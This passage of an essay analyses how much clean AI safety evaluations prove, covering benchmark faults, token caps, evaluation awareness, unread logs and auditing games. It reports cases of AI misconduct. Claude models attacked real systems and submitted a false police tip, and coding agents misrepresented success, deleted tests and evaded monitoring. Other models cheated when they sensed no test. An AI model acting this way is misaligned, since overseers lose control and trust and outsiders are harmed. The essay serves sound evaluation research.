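Most of the new faults that Zhu and colleagues measured made agents look more capable than they were.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Some tasks are impossible by design, and an agent that does nothing passes them | 38 points |
| SWE-Lancer | Building software features | An agent could overwrite the files that tested its work | Up to 100 points |
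| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | The test data varied too little to expose errors | About 31 points |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking websites | The scoring program looked for an attack command in a log, even if the command had never run | 32.5 points |

A poor set-up can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The fault in CVE-Bench, which tests an ability that safety evaluators worry about, would have caused a false alarm. Researchers still worry about this kind of error. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific results, applies the checklist of Zhu and colleagues because inflated scores would look like progress. It also uses a separate agent to score the work on data that the tested agent cannot access.

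A fault that inflates scores does not necessarily weaken a null result. Suppose a scoring program wrongly reports a success in a share g of the tests that should have found nothing, whether or not the model is dangerous. In the notation of the previous section, a dangerous model then gets a null result with probability (1 − s)(1 − g) and a safe one with probability (1 − f)(1 − g). The factor (1 − g) cancels, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. If sensitivity is 90%, g is 30% and there are no other false alarms, a null result still favours safety by 10 to 1. The fault does weaken positive results, which would be conclusive without it but now favour danger by only about 3 to 1.

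A shortcut in a test can hide a dangerous ability when evaluators compare two models. If the old model already scores close to 100% by using the shortcut, a large rise in real ability hardly changes the score. A shortcut can also hide danger when a test gives points for avoiding harmful actions, because an agent that crashes gets full marks. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed the impossible tasks because it had made no forbidden change to a booking. Running the test more times doesn't help in either case, since the shortcut is present in every run.

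### Too few attempts and too small a budget

A model that succeeds at an attack in only 2% of attempts may still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that evaluators see at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
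| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |

Too few attempts is the only fault that running the same test more times can completely fix. McFadyen and colleagues used five attempts on each of their 71 short hacking tasks. With so few attempts, they would usually have missed a 2% success rate on any one task. If the rate had been 2% on every task, they would almost certainly have seen at least one success.

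A limit on the length of each attempt is harder to correct. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because every token costs money. Until recently these caps did little harm, because models lost track of long tasks and gained little from a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models released around November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's testers allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget passed 10 million.

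Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens could misjudge whether the model crosses a safety threshold.

For the longest tasks, a cap on tokens can reduce the success rate to zero. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network that the model has to break into in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If every attempt stops at 10 million, a thousand attempts will probably all fail, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. That limit would be correct for attempts of 10 million tokens, but an attacker could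 use more.

Splitting a budget among several short attempts can help on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that it worked best on self-contained questions and worst where the model had to build on its earlier work, as in software engineering. A 32-step cyberattack is more like the second kind of task.

Token caps cut off the longest tasks first because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. Caps therefore affect a common measure of progress, the length in human working time of the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. When AISI raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. If a developer's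 safety rule took effect at 8 hours, it would apply to these models under the higher cap but not under the lower one.

The software around a model has to let it use the larger budget. Some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested could hold only 200,000 tokens at a time, so their software replaced older material with a summary whenever the total passed 130,000. This let an attempt continue for millions of tokens. Without such a tool, a repeated test would have the same limitation.

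Larger token budgets do not always reveal more ability. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code. It had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

Cost constrains evaluators more than attackers. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At $10 an attempt, an attacker with a 2% success rate would spend an average of $500 per success. To have an 87% chance of detecting that rate on each of 71 tasks, evaluators would have to spend about $71,000 on every model they tested.

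### Refusals counted as failures

A model may fail a test because it declines to do the task. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and willingness separately in four models from 2024. They tested knowledge with chemistry questions related to dangerous work but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

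| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

An evaluator who looked only at the last column could not have distinguished o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1's accuracy on the questions was at least 25 percentage points higher. The chemistry questions are only a rough proxy for the ability to make a weapon, which is much harder than answering them. Bowen and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

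Whether the refusals make a null result misleading depends on the safety claim. They are good evidence that a model is safe to offer through a service its developer controls, as long as nobody finds a way round them, but poor evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Someone who stole its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, could train it to stop refusing, and the knowledge would still be there.

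More runs might help if refusals were random. A model that complies with the same request 15% of the time has an 80% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts. But a 15% rate across many requests may also mean that the model always answers some and always refuses the rest, in which case repetition adds nothing. Evaluators need either harmless substitute questions or a version of the model that does not refuse.

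Companies have often reported tests of a model only with its safety measures or only without them. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had tested o1 both ways, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safety measures. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models without clearly defining the term. Meta wrote only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1.

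### An early version or a short look

Outside evaluators often test a checkpoint, a saved state of a model that is still being developed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic also gave AISI a newer checkpoint, and by June, McFadyen and colleagues had reported that this checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so someone who remembered only the name and the first result would have underestimated the newer one. More runs on the older checkpoint would only have measured that checkpoint more precisely.

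Evaluators may also have too little time or information. METR, the testing organisation, discloses such limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed none, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

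Reviewers with this kind of access can find a weak argument in a report, but not a harmful action that the company overlooked in a transcript. Rereading the report won't reveal that action, though more time helps if evaluators use it for longer attempts or to examine records they hadn't seen. METR later got wider access for another investigation, including transcripts and staff interviews, for an initial eight weeks.

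### Tasks that miss the danger

AISI warned readers not to take the first Cooling Tower result as evidence that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network in front of that equipment, so the test provided almost no information about the ability it was built to measure. More attempts would have helped only if some had got past the network.

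Anthropic's tests missed a danger because they did not include a situation that would reveal it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

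Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. At a rate of 80%, two attempts would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem, whereas repeating the old tests might never have exposed it. Anthropic designed the exercise after the incidents and ran it as a simulation, so these percentages may not carry over to real systems.

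A test of ability can miss a harmful tendency even when it appears during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI noticed and reported this, but a count of how often the model retrieved the data would have measured only its hacking skill, which nobody doubted.

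### Logs that nobody read

Some harmful actions are missing from the results because nobody has read the records. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that belonged in that group. Anthropic's staff came across them in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January, which even an honest count would have missed until then.

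Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first count, but it doesn't show how many incidents the search would miss. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it designed the search.

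Automated monitors can also repeat a model's mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported further cases, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact, which does not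 cover any cases it had not found.

In one of those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

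Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

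For more than two months, Anthropic could truthfully have said it knew of no false police tips from its tests, even though the evidence was already in its logs. The company needed to read those logs. Running the same test again would have produced more unread logs, and perhaps more false tips. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

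## What is a clean result worth when the model can tell it is being tested?

Anthropic could find the false police tip by reading its logs, because the logs contained the harmful action. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the situation as a test, reading the logs would not help, because they would contain only good behaviour.

Photographing stars does not change their positions, and the faults that spoiled the eclipse plates did not depend on which theory was right. The Sun would have warmed the mirror at Sobral whether the deflection was 0.87 or 1.75 arcseconds. In a test of an AI model, the fault can depend on the answer, because only a model with harmful tendencies has any to hide. If such a model recognises the test, it may behave well until the test is over.

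Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and carry on as before. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found in experiments that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

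### What recognition does to the likelihood ratio

Let a be the probability that an unsafe model recognises a test and behaves well because of it. Let s be the test's sensitivity when this does not happen. If a safe model always passes, then

likelihood ratio in favour of safety = 1 / [a + (1 − a)(1 − s)]

The table takes a sensitivity of 90% and the same starting probability of danger as before, 20%.

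| Chance that an unsafe model behaves well because it recognises the test (a) | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 8.5% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 13.8% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 18.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

In the bottom row, safe and unsafe models all behave well in the test, so good behaviour does not distinguish them. The arithmetic is the same as for a run that a hidden fault may have voided. If the model recognises every version of a test, repeating it cannot raise the ratio above 1/a. An evaluator who suspects that a tool crashed can inspect the tool, but transcripts may not show whether a model recognised the test, because a safe model and an unsafe one that recognises it can leave identical transcripts.

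A clean result is weaker evidence of safety the more often an unsafe model would recognise the test and change its behaviour in response. Recognition alone does not weaken the result, because an unsafe model that recognised every test and misbehaved anyway would still be easy to catch. Evaluators cannot directly measure how often both would happen when they don't yet know whether the model is safe. They can measure how often the model recognises tests, and whether its behaviour changes when they make recognition more or less likely.

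### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026 and decided that its own clean result was worth nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model, includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed.

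Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, meaning flagrant departures from the behavior the developer intended. But the model often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and chose not to give a formal assessment. According to the summary, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

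This amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning the result is not evidence either way. Campbell reached the same view of the Goldendale plates in 1920, but only after telling an audience in London that they ruled out the full deflection. Apollo stated this limit before anyone could cite its tests as reassurance. Strictly, the summary goes a little too far. If a badly misaligned model would have given itself away even occasionally, finding nothing is evidence of safety, but too slight to base a decision on.

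Later accounts tend to leave out the shortage of time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, says that Apollo declined because the model mentioned evaluations often enough to make the results unreliable. That was the main reason, but Apollo also thought that better experiments might produce evidence and would take too long to develop. It has continued to test other models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on alignment tests by both Apollo and the UK's AISI.

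Apollo had raised the same doubt about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saying it could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic went further with Claude Haiku 4.5 and withheld the full results of tests that invite a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. It says in the system card, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that it does not trust those results to represent real behaviour because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios.

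### Stated awareness and inferred awareness

The easiest measure of test awareness is how often a model says it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 put the figure at about 13% of the transcripts from its automated tests, and the model made such remarks most often when a scenario was odd or artificial, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*.

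Such counts can fall while the underlying ability rises. AISI spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of it. It also measured awareness in several ways, and Anthropic printed the results:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation during the test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Told which of two conversations was an evaluation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
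| Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations about a fifth as often as the two older models, yet it was the best at identifying them when asked. An evaluator who tracked only the first row would have thought the problem was going away. The second row is the most reliable measure of a model's ability to recognize evaluations, because random guessing would score 50%. The third is harder to interpret, because a model that called every conversation an evaluation would score 100%, and AISI's summary does not report how often the models mistook ordinary conversations for evaluations.

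The first row also shows how much the rate of stated awareness depends on the test. AISI counted remarks about evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, while Apollo found high levels in an early version of the same model. A low rate in one set of tests is therefore little evidence about the rate in another.

Researchers estimate a model's unstated awareness of being tested by looking at its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of transcripts showed internal signs of the model considering that it might be in a test.

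Anthropic's latest figure is for Claude Mythos 5.2 and uses a stricter definition, so it cannot be compared with the 29%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figure is also relevant to Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with added safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

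Using 43% as the value of a in the formula would be wrong. Suppose an unsafe model recognises a random 43% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use. Each test then has a 5.7% chance of exposing it, so the model would pass all of 100 independent tests only about 0.3% of the time.

But models are unlikely to recognise tests at random. The clearest cases in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that hinted at a test. If a model recognises exactly the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, all 100 could give clean results. AISI similarly warned that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

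Cheema's main complaint is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 says almost nothing about whether awareness of being tested makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair. A judge's finding that awareness contributed to a choice does not show that the model would have chosen differently without it. To show that, researchers have to change the model's awareness and run the test again.

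### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

The card for Opus 4.6 describes a similar experiment in more detail. Researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and recorded the activations for each. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". They made four such directions from different kinds of prompts and pushed the model's activations away from each in turn. As a control, they did the same with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

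One of the four directions, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, had a clear effect in Anthropic's automated audits. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions had much smaller effects.

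In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. If the suppression had removed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, this would be strong evidence that the model behaves well regardless of awareness. But in the blackmail test, suppression nearly eliminated remarks about testing, while internal signs of awareness remained fairly common. The model may therefore have behaved well because it was safe or because it still recognised the scenario as a test.

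Anthropic also offers two explanations for the extra misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal's request. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because suppressing test awareness would increase misuse under both.

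Many researchers reply that a model can recognise a test and act no differently. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness was not the main cause of that model's improvement, because the model also improved in situations that could just as easily have arisen in real use, where it had no way to recognise a test. That is good evidence about its behaviour in those situations, but weaker evidence about its behaviour in rare and extreme ones, which are hard to stage without revealing the test. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

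Results from other laboratories are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning had at most small effects on its answers. It also cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which the same kind of change altered how often models took covert actions. The small effects in the first case are weak evidence about unstated awareness, because a model may still recognize a test after its remarks about testing are deleted.

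A newer result suggests models may be changing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Fable models in an environment that tempts them to cheat on a task, then added one line at the start saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
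| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who ran ten independent attempts with Fable 5.2 would see no cheating about 48% of the time with that line in the prompt and under 2% of the time without it. The reply that recognition makes little difference was roughly right for Fable 5.1 but wrong for Fable 5.2, at least in this environment. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and compared the models in only one environment. That environment was chosen because it had shown the most telling change in earlier work.

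The same post describes a score that looked too good. On a cheating benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a weakness in the scoring, the model exploited it. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5.

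### When models behave worse in tests

Knowing it is being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in the tests.

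The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated that purpose. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one had substantial, opposite effects on the results. This may explain why one added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, because the line identified the test as a benchmark and described what it measured.

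Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar in Gemini. The model took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In one transcript, it reasoned that the "solution" was to blackmail a character named Kyle.

If models behave worse when they know they are being tested, bad results lose more of their value than clean ones. Suppose the test still catches 90% of unsafe models, but 20% of safe ones now fail because they treat the test as a game. A clean result is then 8 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, down from 10 times. A bad result, which would have been conclusive, is only 4.5 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Evaluators seldom know whether awareness makes a particular model behave better or worse in a particular test.

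A model can also mistake reality for a simulation, as some Claude models did when they attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. If a model behaves worse when it believes nothing is real, its bad behaviour in simulations may therefore be a fair warning of how it will sometimes behave in reality.

### Realistic tests, real use and internal readings

The most direct remedy is to build tests that a model cannot tell from real use, which lowers the value of a in the formula. AISI's sabotage tests show how hard this is. They simulated work inside an AI company, yet Opus 4.6 identified the simulation in four out of five pairs. Better models tend to be better at spotting tests, so a setting that is realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra included simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, so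 the tasks came from real use.

Realism can also conflict with safety, as when Mythos 5 affected outsiders during AISI's hacking exercise. Anthropic says that live internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. A closed network protects outsiders but gives a model one more sign that it is in a test.

Studying real use avoids the need to imitate it, so the model has no test to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Others merged code without permission or claimed approval they had never received.

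These harms are common, and a sample of that size is more than large enough to find them. For a harm that never appeared in 8,600 independent sessions, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one in 2,900 sessions, which is not reassuring if a single case could be catastrophic. Ordinary coding work also offers few chances for the worst kinds of sabotage. Developers get this evidence only once people are using the model, though they can get some of it earlier from a limited trial, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

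Evaluators learn most from real use when they compare it with tests of the same decision, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the model behaves the same way in both, awareness of being tested is probably not distorting that test much. If it behaves differently, the difference shows the direction and size of the error. OpenAI has begun to track this gap for that reason. The comparison works only for situations that occur often enough in real use to count, so evaluators cannot use it to check a test of blackmail or murder.

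Readings of internal activity can reach those extreme cases, but their accuracy is uncertain. For the blackmail test, Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a version of Opus 4.6 trained to describe in words what a pattern of activations represents. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any token mentioned a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would count 64% of transcripts as aware even if the model never was. The oracle could also miss awareness that it had not learned to describe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

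Readings of a model's internal activity are more useful when researchers can also change that activity and observe the effect, provided that the change works. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are harmless annotations, to its code in evaluations but not in real use. Shifting its internal activity towards real use made the type hints rarer during tests, so the technique revealed some of the hidden difference. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the habit, whereas with Opus 4.6 researchers did not know whether there was any hidden difference to find.

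A related risk is that a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately underperform. Anthropic reported no explicit case of this in Opus 4.6.

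## How can evaluators show that their test would have found the problem?

Evaluators can create a positive control by planting a flaw, as researchers did with the type-hint habit. They can estimate their test's sensitivity by running the full procedure on several such cases and calculating the share of flaws it finds. A negative control is a case known to be free of the problem, as Eddington's check plates were free of the Sun's influence. Running the procedure on negative controls shows how often it raises a false alarm.

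### A false signal in the data

The LIGO observatory in the United States and Virgo in Italy look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that general relativity predicts. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly, so the physicists had no real signal to test their methods on. They agreed to a "blind injection" instead. Under the rules in *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, three or four people secretly planted a small number of false signals, possibly none. They could do this by moving the detectors' mirrors, according to Scientific American. The detectors recorded every injection, and the analysts promised not to look at those records.

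On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty saw a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival, according to LIGO. They knew it might be a drill but alerted partner telescopes anyway. After months of work, the analysts estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee checked it, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false.

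The secret team had planted the merger of a neutron star and a black hole. The analysts had found a merger at the right time, but they thought it involved two black holes and placed it in the wrong part of the sky. Both mistakes came from the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. When the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the planted values. A positive control can be faulty, and people may then blame the test for the control's errors.

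One success in one attempt is weak evidence about a detection rate. A search that detects only 5% of signals would still have a 5% chance of succeeding, and this signal was strong. LIGO and Virgo also test their searches on many simulated signals, which measures the rate better. The blind injection tested whether hundreds of people would reach the right decision when they did not know if there was anything to find.

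### Auditing games

AI researchers run a similar exercise called an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to identify it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had a hidden goal that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The auditors had to identify the single goal behind all these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

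Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic reran the challenge to test a tool that translates internal activity into text, this time without giving the auditor the training data. The last column of the table assumes no false alarms.

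| Auditor | Found the hidden goal | Likelihood ratio of a null result in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 3 of 4 | 4 |
| Many AI agents, findings pooled | 42% | 1.7 |
| One AI agent | 13% | 1.1 |
| AI agent with the translation tool, no training data | 12–15% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| AI agent without the translation tool | Under 3% | At most 1.03 |

The flaw was the same throughout, but the detection rate ranged from under 3% to 75%, so a company can't cite the success of the human teams as evidence that its automated audit works. The human teams' 75% is also a rough figure, because three successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

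Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent examined all five using the settings of a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

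The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts of the other two contained clear sabotage, and the agent had flagged many of them individually. But its overall summaries left these cases out, and many milder oddities obscured them in the averages. The audit would have missed both saboteurs if Bowman hadn't read the highest-scoring transcripts.

### What nine finds in ten are worth

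Suppose that evaluators run an audit on ten models, each with a different planted flaw, and find the flaw in nine. If the sensitivity were exactly 90% and there were no false alarms, a later null result would favour safety by 10 to 1. Ten trials cannot establish the rate that precisely. The exact 95% interval runs between the two rates at which a result this extreme would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower end solves

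10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives p = 55.5%. The upper end solves 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 99.7%. At the lower end the null result is worth only 2.2 to 1, and at the upper end about 400 to 1.

For a single number, evaluators can average over the sensitivities that remain plausible. If they treated every sensitivity as equally probable before the control, the chance that the audit misses the next flaw is

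(1 miss + 1) / (10 trials + 2) = 1/6

A null result is then six times as likely if the danger is absent as if it is present. In the running example, it lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 4.0%, compared with 2.4% if the sensitivity were known to be 90%.

| Control found | 95% interval for the sensitivity | Likelihood ratio across the interval | Ratio after averaging | Probability of danger after a null result |
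|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% | 2.2 to about 400 | 6.0 | 4.0% |
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% | 3.2 to 81 | 7.3 | 3.3% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% | 5.7 to 20 | 9.3 | 2.6% |

All of this depends on what counts as a trial. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using conversation alone, it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Evaluators who used animal welfare as their only control would report a sensitivity of 94%. If they then tested for deference to users and found none, they would take the null result as 16 to 1 evidence that the behaviour was absent, when it was only 1.4 to 1. Another 64 runs on animal welfare would not correct this error,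 because they would not measure how often the agent detects deference.

Across all 14 behaviours, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. These rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. It made ten guesses per run, and a judge who knew the answer counted the run as a success if any guess was right, but real auditors would not know which guess to believe.

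### Models with nothing to find

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent's task was to find it. These rates therefore cannot show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

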